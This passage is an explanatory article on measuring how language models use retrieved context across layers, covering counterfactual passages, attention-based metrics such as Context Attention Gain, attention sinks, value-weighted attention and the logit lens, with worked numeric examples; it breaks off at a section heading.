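# Measuring how language models use retrieved context, layer by layer

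## What happens when a language model answers from retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches relevant documents and adds them to a language model's prompt alongside the question. The model then generates its answer from both. Developers use RAG to supply facts missing from the model's training data, but it requires extra storage, and extra computing at answer time (*From Lookups to Lessons*, 2026).

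Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which describes a system that joins a retriever to a generator. The retriever turned the question into a vector (a list of numbers) and looked for the best matches among the vectors for 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. The generator, a 400-million-parameter language model called BART, took the question and a retrieved passage as one joined text and wrote the answer. The researchers could update the information available to the system by replacing the index of passages with a newer one.

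Lewis and colleagues trained the two parts together. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a simpler method, which joins text found by an off-the-shelf search system to the question. Layer-by-layer measurement mostly deals with prompts built this way. The documents in the prompt are the *retrieved context*. The part that determines the correct answer is the *evidence*, which may be a single name in several pages. Much of the rest can be useless or harmful. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) distinguish relevant documents, which contain the answer or directly support it, from distracting ones, which resemble the question but don't support the answer, and random ones, which are unrelated to the question.

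### Two sources for one answer

A language model also has *parametric knowledge*, which is whatever it learned in training and can state without the context. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets and that govern its computation. Lewis and colleagues found evidence of this knowledge in their results on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. When no retrieved document contained the correct answer, their system still gave it 11.8% of the time. A system that could only copy from the documents would have scored zero on these questions, though clues in the documents may account for some of the correct answers.

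A correct answer does not show whether the model took it from the context or from parametric knowledge. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Bai, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in its prompt template. The model is instructed to give the correct answer based on a passage about the Moon landing of July 1969. The passage has one alteration, which is that the mission commander who becomes the first human on the lunar surface is named "Paul". The question is who took the first steps on the Moon in 1969. A model that answers "Paul" has used the context, while one that answers "Neil Armstrong" has relied on parametric knowledge. With the unaltered passage, the model would answer "Neil Armstrong" whether it used the context or parametric knowledge.

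A passage like this, edited so that its answer differs from the one the model learned in training, is called a *counterfactual context*. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) developed a way to make such passages in bulk in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software takes questions, each with an answer and a passage that contains it. It keeps the cases where the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage with a substitute, usually of the same type. In one example, the edited passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answers "Germany".

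To put a number on this, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. They then computed a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of edited cases in which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute. A model that gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times has a ratio of 0.25. The "something else" answers drop out of the formula, which is a real loss, since the edits produced a good many of them. The models of 2021 went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases after training on Natural Questions and up to 75% after training on a news dataset. Those figures are history now, but the editing method is still in use, and the test set on which Bai and colleagues took their layer readings,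 NQ-Swap, comes from it.

Swapping names can make a passage ungrammatical. Human graders judged 84% of the same-type substitutions grammatical, against 98% of the original passages, and *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) warns of the same problem. The swap can also leave clues to the original answer. In the Moon passage, Aldrin, the Eagle and the date all still point to Armstrong, so a model can arrive at the "parametric" answer partly because of the context.

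A model that outputs the answer from its context may still contain the answer from its parameters, and vice versa. *DisentQA* (2022) describes a model, trained partly on counterfactual contexts, that gives both answers to the same question at once.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Software first splits the Moon prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector from a lookup table, and from then on the model works only with vectors. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, which have the same design but different parameters. Bai and colleagues used OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 16 layers.

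The easiest way to follow the computation is to think of each token as having a running state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out in this way, under the field's name for the running state, the *residual stream*. A layer does not replace the state. It adds to it twice, first from an attention block and then from a feed-forward block:

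$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}^{\ell}(x_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, x_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{\ell}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state of token number $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention term uses the states of all tokens up to $i$, while the feed-forward term uses only the state of token $i$, so information can move from one token to another only through attention. For the name "Paul" to get from the passage to the end of the prompt, attention has to move it there, in one step or several.

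An attention block consists of many *heads* that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a score for that token and for every earlier one. The score is the product of a "query" vector, which the head derives from the state of the token it is updating, and a "key" vector, which it derives from the state of the token it may draw on. A function called softmax turns the scores into *attention weights*:

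$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that this head gives to token $j$, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. For each token $i$, a head's weights sum to 1.

Suppose that only three tokens matter to a head at the last token of the Moon prompt, with scores of 2 for "Paul", 1 for "steps" and 0 for "Eagle". The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the score of "Paul" rises to 3, its weight rises to 0.84 and the weight of "steps" drops to 0.11, although its score is still 1. Comparisons of attention between two models or two prompts therefore have to account for the fact that a token's weight can change because another token's score did.

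The head then transforms the states of the tokens it attends to, averages them according to the weights, and adds the result to the running state. The weights determine how much each transformed vector counts in the average, but they don't show the vector's content or size. Ferrando and colleagues warn that analyzing the weights alone overlooks the size.

The feed-forward block comes next, and here the models that Bai and colleagues study differ from the standard design. They are *mixture-of-experts models*, in which each layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, called *experts*, instead of one. A small network called the *router* scores the experts for each token and activates only the few that score highest. The layer then adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the expert's score. OLMoE-1B-7B activates 8 of 64 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral-8x7B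 activates 2 of 8. This design increases a model's capacity while keeping the computation per token low. OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion of them on any one token. The experts contain no attention heads, so a different choice of experts at one layer can change attention only at later layers, by changing the states those layers receive.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state of the *final prompt token*, the last token before the answer starts, by an output matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Paul" has the highest probability, a model that always picks the most likely token starts its answer with "Paul". For a longer answer, the model appends each new token to the text and repeats the computation.

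All the evidence that affects the first word of the answer has to be in the final prompt token's state by the last layer, so many measurements start there. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial, explains that this state can reflect the whole prompt because attention heads have mixed information from earlier tokens into it. Yeh and Li chose the same token because it directly conditions the output and is easy to compare across prompts, but they acknowledge that measuring there misses what happens at the other tokens.

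### Much of the reading happens earlier

A count of the attention weight on context tokens may miss much of the information that comes from the context. At every layer, each token draws on itself and the tokens before it, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. In the Moon prompt, the passage comes before the question, so the question's tokens can take in information from the passage from the first layer on. By the middle layers, the state of "steps" may already contain something about Paul. A head at the final prompt token that attends to "steps" would then pick up information from the context, but the count would not include it.

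Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, give the best evidence that this early reading matters. They tested 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice reading questions, with the passage first, then the question, then the four options. In one experiment, they blocked only the option tokens' attention to the passage. Accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%, even though the final prompt token could still attend to the whole passage.

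When they instead put the passage last, so that the model could not use it when processing the question and options, accuracy was 54.54%, nearly the same as with no passage at all. Part of the damage in the blocking experiment might come from putting the model in a condition absent from its training. But Ok and Lee also took the option states from the better ordering and inserted them into the passage-last one, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average. The Moon prompt has no options, so these effects may differ in size there.

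Order matters in commercial models as well. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the whole prompt twice, so that every token of the second copy could draw on every token of the first. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never fell significantly. In the largest gain they quote, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help.

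The role of the earlier tokens is less clear. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that whether a model can later copy a name depends on the attention that surrounding context tokens gave to the name, even though those tokens generally do not hold the name themselves. In the Moon passage, then, the words after "Paul" might help the model find the name without holding a second copy of it.

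### What a layer reading might tell

A researcher with access to a model's internals can record all of these weights and states for any prompt. The question is whether readings at each layer can show how the model found its answer, and not only that its internals changed. Bai and colleagues compared models before and after retraining the routers, and measured the change at each layer in attention to the context, attention to the answer and the probability of the answer. They proposed that middle layers attend broadly to the context and pick out what may be relevant, and that deeper layers then narrow to the key evidence, so that the model appears to "think twice". This can be called the *scan-then-focus hypothesis*.

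*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) gives reason for caution about that claim, even before it is tested. The paper describes separate sets of components for answering from the context and from parametric knowledge. Certain heads attended strongly to the answer in the context even when the model answered from parametric knowledge. This suggests that a model could attend to "Paul" and still output "Neil Armstrong".

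Yeh and Li draw a rather different conclusion from the states of three recent models, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next. In Llama 4, the states for prompts with random documents separated from the rest by about layer 23, while those for relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35. Towards the final layers, the states for prompts with a relevant document moved close to those for prompts with no document, and Yeh and Li conclude that late layers increasingly favour parametric knowledge. Their accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that conclusion. Given one relevant document, Llama 4 correctly answered 62.8% of the trivia questions it had got wrong unaided, so the document's content still determined many answers even where the final states were similar.

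## Measuring how much attention each layer gives to the retrieved text

Attention is the most direct of the layer measurements. A layer's *context attention* is the sum of its attention weights on the retrieved context, a number between 0 and 1. Calculating it involves several choices, and researchers who make them differently can get opposite results from the same model.

### From a prompt to one number per layer

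The first step is to mark which tokens belong to the passage and which to the answer. The software that splits text into tokens can usually report which characters each token covers, so the passage's tokens can be found from where it begins and ends. In the Moon prompt these run from "Mission commander Paul" to the end of the passage, leaving out the instruction before it, the question after it and any formatting that the software adds. The answer tokens are those of "Paul", which occurs twice. Printing the marked tokens as text for a few prompts helps catch errors. A simple search can miss the name, because many models have different tokens for "Paul" after a space and "Paul" at the start of a line, and a length limit can cut a passage short. Bai and colleagues set their limit at 300 tokens.

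Next, the researcher runs the model once on the prompt, with the software set to return attention weights. Each head in each layer produces a square table with a row and a column for every token. Each row holds one token's attention weights for itself and the tokens before it. For each layer, the researcher takes the last row, which belongs to the final prompt token, averages it across the heads, and adds up the entries in the columns for the retrieved passage. If a layer had two heads, and one gave 0.30 of its attention to the passage and the other gave 0.10, the layer's context attention would be 0.20.

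In symbols, the context attention that Bai and colleagues compute is

$$\alpha_\ell(i) = \sum_{k\in C_i}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_{\ell h}(i,k).$$

Here $i$ indexes the prompts, $\ell$ indexes the layers, and $H$ is the number of heads in a layer. Head $h$ gives token $k$ the weight $w_{\ell h}(i,k)$ in the last row of its table. The context tokens occupy the set of positions $C_i$, and $\alpha_\ell(i)$ is the context attention.

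They compute this for the untuned model and for the same model after *router tuning*, which retrains only the routers. The relative change on a prompt is the tuned value divided by the untuned one, minus 1, and they average it over all $N$ prompts. The result is the *Context Attention Gain*:

$$\text{CAG}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(i)}{\alpha_\ell^{\text{untuned}}(i)}-1\right).$$

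A CAG of 0.5 at layer 12 means that context attention at that layer rose by 50% on the average prompt. The paper gives no separate formula for the *Answer Attention Gain* (AAG) and introduces it with the word "Similarly". The natural reading is to replace $C_i$ with the positions of the answer's tokens in the context and keep the rest unchanged. This doesn't settle whether every copy of the answer counts. Someone who marked only the first "Paul" in the Moon passage would record no gain if tuning shifted the model's attention to the second.

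### Why a few prompts can dominate the average

Bai and colleagues describe CAG in words as an "average difference", but the formula is an average of ratios, and the two can be far apart. Take three prompts at one layer:

| Prompt | Context attention, untuned | Context attention, tuned | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | +200% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.44 | +10% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | −10% |
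| All three | 0.92 (total) | 0.95 (total) | +67% (mean of ratios) |

The CAG is +67%, while the total attention on the context rose by 3%. Nearly all of the CAG comes from prompt A, where the model barely attended to the passage before or after tuning. If attention in prompt C had dropped to 0.40 instead of 0.45, the total would have fallen by 2% and the CAG would still be +63%.

Averages of ratios are also biased upwards when the data are noisy, because a relative fall stops at −100% while a relative rise has no limit. Suppose tuning only shuffled the values, so that one prompt went from 0.02 to 0.04 and another from 0.04 to 0.02. The mean relative change would be +25%, although the average attention is the same as before. This bias affects AAG more than CAG, since an answer is often only a token or two long and the untuned model's attention to it can be close to zero.

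The same problem affects comparisons between layers, which the scan-then-focus hypothesis depends on. A layer where context attention rises from 0.05 to 0.10 on every prompt has a CAG of 100%, while one where it rises from 0.50 to 0.60 has a CAG of 20%, even though the second increase is twice as large. A peak in the CAG curve may therefore mark the layers where the untuned model attended least to the context, and readers can't check this from the curve alone.

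Relative change puts layers and models with different usual levels of context attention on one scale, but other summaries do this with less distortion. For the three prompts above, the change in the total is +3%, the median relative change is +10%, and the geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite, is +44%. The plain average difference is 0.01. Publishing both models' average context attention at every layer, next to the gain, would let readers see whether a large gain comes from a large shift in attention or a small denominator.

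A long passage receives more attention than a short one simply because it has more tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly over a prompt with 200 context tokens and 50 others, context attention would be 0.80. With 20 context tokens, it would be 0.29. Dividing by the number of context tokens corrects for this, which matters when comparing different passages, or the evidence with the rest of the passage. CAG doesn't need this correction because both models process the same prompt, so the token count would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

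### Reading from the answer instead of the prompt

Measuring attention at the final prompt token is convenient because the model hasn't generated anything yet, so both models receive the same text and one run is enough. However, this measurement covers only the choice of the first answer token. When the answer is a long name or a sentence, the model uses the context again for each later token.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, use a definition that takes its reading from the answer. Their main subject is a training reward for models that work through long documents in pieces, and the attention scores serve as a comparison. They give a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a passage, a question and the correct answer, take the weights from the last layer only, and average over its heads. If the answer has $r$ tokens and the passage $m$, and $w_{tk}$ is the averaged weight from answer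 token $t$ to passage token $k$, the two scores are

$$\text{mass} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r}\left(w_{t1}+\cdots+w_{tm}\right), \qquad \text{top1} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{t=1}^{r}\max\left(w_{t1},\ldots,w_{tm}\right).$$

The first measure, ATTN-MASS, is context attention averaged over the answer tokens. The second, ATTN-TOP1, averages only the largest weight each answer token gives to the passage. Suppose the passage has four tokens and the answer has two. The first answer token gives the passage tokens weights of 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and the second gives them 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The two answer tokens' weights total 0.40 and 0.30, so ATTN-MASS is 0.35. Their largest weights are 0.30 and 0.10, so ATTN-TOP1 is 0.20.

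Han and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify a passage that supports the answer. From SQuAD, a collection of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, they kept the questions that the model answered incorrectly without the passage and correctly with it. For each question, they had Gemini 3 Flash preview write two false passages with the same topic and style but different key facts. They ranked the three passages by score and recorded 1 if the true one came first, 1/2 if it came second and 1/3 if it came last. ATTN-MASS averaged 0.588, while random ordering would average about 0.61, so the total attention on a passage was no better than chance at identifying the one that supported the answer. ATTN-TOP1 did better, at 0.792, and a score for how much the passage raised the probability of the correct answer reached 0.977.

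This result comes from one small model at one layer, and middle layers might do better. The advantage of ATTN-TOP1 may also come simply from repeated words. The true passage contains the answer's words, and Gemini was instructed not to reveal the answer directly. When the answer is already in the input, its tokens may attend to earlier copies of themselves.

Reading attention from the answer tokens' rows is also off by one position, because a language model uses each token's row to predict the *next* token. The model predicts the first answer token from the final prompt token's row, which both of Han and colleagues' formulas leave out. If the answer is the single token "Paul", the formulas measure where the model attends when it predicts the token after "Paul". To measure the attention behind each answer token, a researcher has to use the row one position earlier, starting with the final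 prompt token and stopping before the last answer token.

Attention can be averaged over each model's own answer or over the correct answer. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) averages over the tokens each model generates. This keeps the measurement close to what the model did, but two models that answer differently are then compared on different text. Forcing the correct answer on both models keeps the text the same, but one of them may then be processing words it would never have written.

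### Averaging the heads or taking the strongest

Uzunoglu and colleagues also treat the heads differently. For each head, they average the attention on the documents over answer tokens and test questions, then report the highest average in each layer, because earlier work found that a few specialised heads retrieve information from the context. They compare Qwen3 models fine-tuned with relevant documents in the prompt against models fine-tuned on questions and answers alone. On this measure, the models trained with documents attended more to the context, mainly in the middle layers.

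Averaging across heads can hide a large change in one of them. If one head in a layer of 16 raises its attention to the context from 0.10 to 0.90 while the other 15 stay at 0.30, the average rises only from 0.29 to 0.34, but the maximum rises from 0.30 to 0.90. The maximum can hide changes in the rest of the layer. If one head gives the context 0.95 in both models, the maximum stays the same however much the other 15 change below that level. The maximum can also come from different heads in different models, so a rise does not show that any particular head changed. Taking the strongest head for each question and then averaging gives a higher figure than Uzunoglu and colleagues' procedure whenever the strongest head varies between questions.

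A researcher can also select a few heads beforehand and track only those. This gives the clearest signal if the selection is good, but the researcher needs to select the heads using separate data, or they will look informative partly because of how they were chosen. For an open question, such as whether a layer's attention is broad or focused, it is safest to keep the value for every head and look at how the values vary across heads before reducing them to one number.

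*RAGViz* (Wang, He and Xiong, 2024) shows users which retrieved documents a generated phrase attended to. It averages more than the other methods do, combining attention over all heads and all layers. That suits a display, but it removes the differences between layers that the other methods were designed to measure.

| Definition | Rows it uses | Heads | Layers | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
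| Bai and colleagues | Final prompt token | Average | Each layer | Relative change between two models |
| Han and colleagues | Tokens of the correct answer | Average | Last layer | Total weight, or largest single weight |
| Uzunoglu and colleagues | Tokens of the generated answer | Strongest | Each layer | Total weight |
| Wang and colleagues | Tokens the user selects in the output | Average | Average of all | Total weight per document |

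### The attention sink

A disproportionate share of a model's attention goes to a token that carries little information and has nothing to do with the question. This token, called an *attention sink*, is usually the first in the prompt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of this effect. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the highest attention in 98% of the heads.

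A common explanation for the sink is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and the surplus goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it. The word in that position hardly matters. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) traces the effect partly to the first token being able to attend only to itself, which leaves its state unmixed with any other. If a prompt opens directly with a document, the sink falls inside the retrieved context, and context attention may be close to 1 whether or not the head uses the document's content. The template that Bai and colleagues use opens with an instruction, so attention to the first token isn't counted as context attention.

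Even outside the context, the sink affects the measurement, because it and the context share the same total. Suppose that the final prompt token gives 0.80 to the sink, 0.15 to the context and 0.05 to everything else. After tuning, the sink's share drops to 0.70 and the rest grows in proportion, to 0.225 and 0.075. Context attention has risen by 50%, yet the context still gets three times as much as the other text. To take the sink out, the researcher divides by what remains:

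$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{1 - a_{\text{sink}}},$$

where $a_{\text{sink}}$ is the weight on the sink. The result is 0.75 before and after.

This matters especially for Bai and colleagues, because they change the routers of mixture-of-experts models, where the sink can depend on a handful of experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pruning a few of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced attention to the sink by around 90% or more. Router tuning is a much gentler change than pruning, and nobody seems to have checked whether it weakens the sink in OLMoE or MiniCPM. If it does, CAG would rise at many layers without the model having learned anything about context. This is easy to check, since $a_{\text{sink}}$ is already a column in the researcher's table.

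The attention sink also affects how attention to the retrieved text changes across layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2-7B the first token gets little attention in the initial layers and then suddenly a large share at around layer 2. This leaves less attention for the retrieved text, so a steep fall after the first layers may be weak evidence of how the model uses the passage.

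Removing the first token may not remove every attention sink. Su and colleagues note that sinks also form on full stops, line breaks and words with little meaning, which occur in any passage. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that appear only in the middle layers of some models. In DeepSeek-14B, some of these tokens look ordinary until layer 22 and then behave much like the sink at the start. If one of them were in the passage, deeper layers would appear to narrow their attention to a single spot, as the scan-then-focus hypothesis predicts. A simple control is to keep the passage and change the question. When the passage comes first, its token states stay the same, so a sink should keep attracting attention whatever the question, while attention to evidence should move.

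Some researchers use a threshold to find sinks automatically. Su and colleagues call a token a sink if the total attention it receives from all tokens is more than $\tau$ times the average, and one earlier study set $\tau$ to 1,000. That value can't detect any sinks in short prompts. In a 300-token prompt, for example, each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1 and no token can receive more than 300.

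Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights can hide the fact that a head is nearly idle. A head that gives 0.98 of its attention to the sink is probably adding little to the state at that token. But if it gives 0.015 to the context and 0.005 elsewhere, its rescaled context attention is 0.75, which would be among the highest in the layer. Averaging the raw weights over heads before dividing reduces this distortion, because a nearly idle head then adds almost nothing to the numerator or the denominator. Suppose a second head gives 0.10 to the sink, 0.30 to the context and 0.60 elsewhere. Rescaling each head first gives an average of 0.54 for the two heads, while averaging first gives 0.34, close to the second head's own rescaled value of 0.33.

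It is also uncertain whether the sink is empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, cites an argument that the sink holds structured information about the whole input and influences what the model writes. That argument is less applicable here if the first token comes before the passage, because the token then cannot hold anything from the passage. Reporting context attention both with and without the sink takes little effort, and a conclusion that holds in only one version is weak.

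Raw context attention is hard to compare between older models and newer ones whose designers have tried to remove the attention sink. According to Su and colleagues, GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned term that absorbs surplus attention. Where that term is an extra entry in the softmax, the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than 1. Qwen3-Next multiplies the output of attention by an input-dependent gate, so a head can put most of its weight on the context and still pass on almost nothing if its gate is nearly closed.

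### Weights and the vectors they multiply

Even without a gate, a high weight can have a small effect if the vector it multiplies is short, which happens in every model. A head averages transformed states called *value vectors*, which differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a simple example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

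Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product. They write a head's output for token $i$ as

$$\mathbf y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(\mathbf x_j), \qquad f(\mathbf x) = (\mathbf x\mathbf W^V+\mathbf b^V)\,\mathbf W^O,$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is now a single attention weight, $\mathbf x_j$ is the state of token $j$, and the matrices $\mathbf W^V$ and $\mathbf W^O$ and the vector $\mathbf b^V$ are parameters of the model. In place of $\alpha_{i,j}$ they record the length of the vector $\alpha_{i,j} f(\mathbf x_j)$.

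They tried it on BERT, a language model from 2018, with 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads gave large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two paragraphs, but the contributions of these tokens were mostly small when measured by length. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. BERT also had shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones.

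The central finding from BERT also holds in newer models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, at the last token of each text. The first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as that of an ordinary token in the same head. Within a head, the value vectors of ordinary tokens were nearly equal in length.

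For context attention, the main effect of weighting by value is to reduce the sink's share without removing it. In the earlier example, the sink gets 0.80 of the attention, the context 0.15 and everything else 0.05. If the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as the others, the contributions are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.05. The context's share is then 54%, compared with 15% using raw weights and 75% with the sink removed. The sink can still make the largest contribution despite its short vector. Mudarisov and colleagues found that heads where this happens were the most common type in some of their models.

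A vector's length is still an imperfect guide to its influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may carry something other than the answer. Kobayashi and colleagues' method corrects one specific error, counting attention that adds almost nothing to the head's output. It takes more work than reading off the weights, because the software has to record the value vectors and apply the output matrix for each head. A researcher who has already removed the attention sink and is comparing ordinary words in a passage may find that the method changes little.

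### Getting hold of the weights

All of these measures require access to the model's internals. Companies that sell access to closed models return text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but not attention weights, so outsiders can take these measurements only on models whose parameters are public.

With an open model, the usual obstacle is that fast attention software doesn't return the attention weights, because it processes them in small blocks and discards each block after use. When Wang and colleagues built RAGViz in 2024, they generated answers with vLLM, a library for running models quickly. vLLM did not return attention, so they had to run the prompt and the finished answer through the model again with a slower library from Hugging Face. With Llama-2-7b and answers of up to 100 tokens, generation took a median of 1.46 seconds and the second pass took another 1.19.

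For long prompts, the full attention tables are too large to store. A model with 16 layers of 16 heads produces 256 tables. Together they hold 23 million numbers for a 300-token prompt and 2.6 trillion for a 100,000-token prompt, which is about five terabytes at two bytes per number. The measures that use only the final prompt token need just one row of each table, and 256 rows of 100,000 numbers take up about 50 megabytes. A researcher can run the fast software, save the final token's query vector and the key vectors of all tokens, and compute that row separately.

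Some recent models have layers with no row of softmax weights to add up. These layers fold the tokens they have processed into a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Qwen3-Next mixes them with ordinary attention layers. Other models restrict some layers to a window of nearby tokens. If the passage lies outside the window, context attention at that layer is zero by design, and CAG would divide by zero. A curve over the layers of such a model has to leave these layers out. Information from the passage can still move through them unmeasured, which limits any claim about the order in which the model does things.

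The final prompt token is a poor place to measure attention in models that reason in text before they answer. It may come thousands of tokens before the answer, and the model can attend to the context again at any token in between, so low attention at the final prompt token would mean very little. Measuring at the last token before the answer does not solve the problem, because the model may already have written "the passage names Paul" in its reasoning, and attention to the reasoning does not count as context attention. Averaging over all the reasoning tokens includes the model's later attention to the context, but two models, or one model before and after tuning, will write different reasoning of different lengths, so there are no matching rows to compare.

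## Measuring how probable the answer is at each layer

Attention weights show which tokens a head draws on, but not what the model is about to answer. To estimate that at a middle layer, researchers use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output matrix early to turn the layer's state into word probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and tried it on GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, but later ones gave plausible guesses that came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. For example, after "model with 175", the top guess was "million" for some layers and a comma at the last one, while the actual text continued with "billion".

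### Applying the output matrix early

For the Moon prompt, a reading at layer 12 starts with the state of the final prompt token after that layer. Software rescales the state with the *final normalisation*, a step that the model itself performs between its last layer and the output matrix. The output matrix and softmax then work as they do after the last layer, and the researcher looks up the probability of "Paul". The lens takes its name from *logits*, the scores before softmax. In symbols,

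$$p_\ell(y) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_y,$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the state of the final prompt token after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the output matrix and $y$ is the answer token.

Each layer only adds to the state, so the last state equals $x^{\ell}$ plus everything the later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those later additions to zero. The reading is therefore the output of a shortened model, and the model was not trained to work without its later layers.

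No layers follow the last one, so the lens has to reproduce the model's real output there. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models produce words that the prompt forbids, checks this for every prompt. The check is worth copying because some software returns the last state already normalised, and code that normalises it again will get different probabilities.

Bai and colleagues take such readings from the untuned model and the router-tuned one. Their *Answer Probability Gain* (APG) has the same form as CAG, with the probability of the correct answer in place of context attention:

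$$\text{APG}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{p_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(y_i)}{p_\ell^{\text{untuned}}(y_i)}-1\right).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to prompt $i$. In the Moon prompt, that is "Paul".

The paper mentions the output matrix but not the final normalisation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) includes the normalisation in its formula, while *LLM Microscope* (2025), which also studies how models use context, multiplies the raw state by the output matrix.

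Leaving it out can produce a rising curve on its own, because the scores grow with the length of the state. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that this length grows rapidly with depth in Llama 3.1 70B. Suppose the state keeps its direction but becomes four times as long, so that the score for "Paul" goes from 0.5 above the score for "Neil" to 2 above it. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "Paul" would rise from 62% to 88% even though the later layers had added nothing new. Bai and colleagues have published their code, so readers can check what they did.

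### Answers of more than one token

APG assigns a single probability to the "true answer tokens", but the paper doesn't explain how it combines the probabilities of multiple tokens. This affects a good part of the data, since the answers in the paper's examples include full names like "Harry Dean Stanton" as well as single words like "Tahiti".

The simplest method is to score only the answer's first token, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* does. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the first content token for open-ended questions. Scoring one token needs only one reading per layer, at the final prompt token, but it fails when two rival answers start with the same token. For example, if a tokenizer splits 1964 into "19" and "64" and 1969 into "19" and "69", the first token can't separate the two years.

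Another method is to append the answer to the prompt, read the log-probability of each answer token and average them. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) uses this length-normalised score to compare an older answer with a newer one. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long, but it can overcorrect. Suppose "Paul" has a probability of 0.10 and "Neil" 0.05, and that "Armstrong" follows "Neil" with probability 0.98. The normalised score for "Neil Armstrong" corresponds to a probability of about 0.22 per token, which is higher than the 0.10 for "Paul", even though the model is twice as likely to start its answer with "Paul".

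The tokens of one answer also become readable at different depths. Gupta and colleagues asked four open models for facts and looked for the layer at which each token of a correct answer first ranked highest. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, this was around layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. An average over all three tokens will therefore start to rise many layers before the first token's probability does, even though the first token determines which answer the model gives.

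### A large gain on a tiny probability

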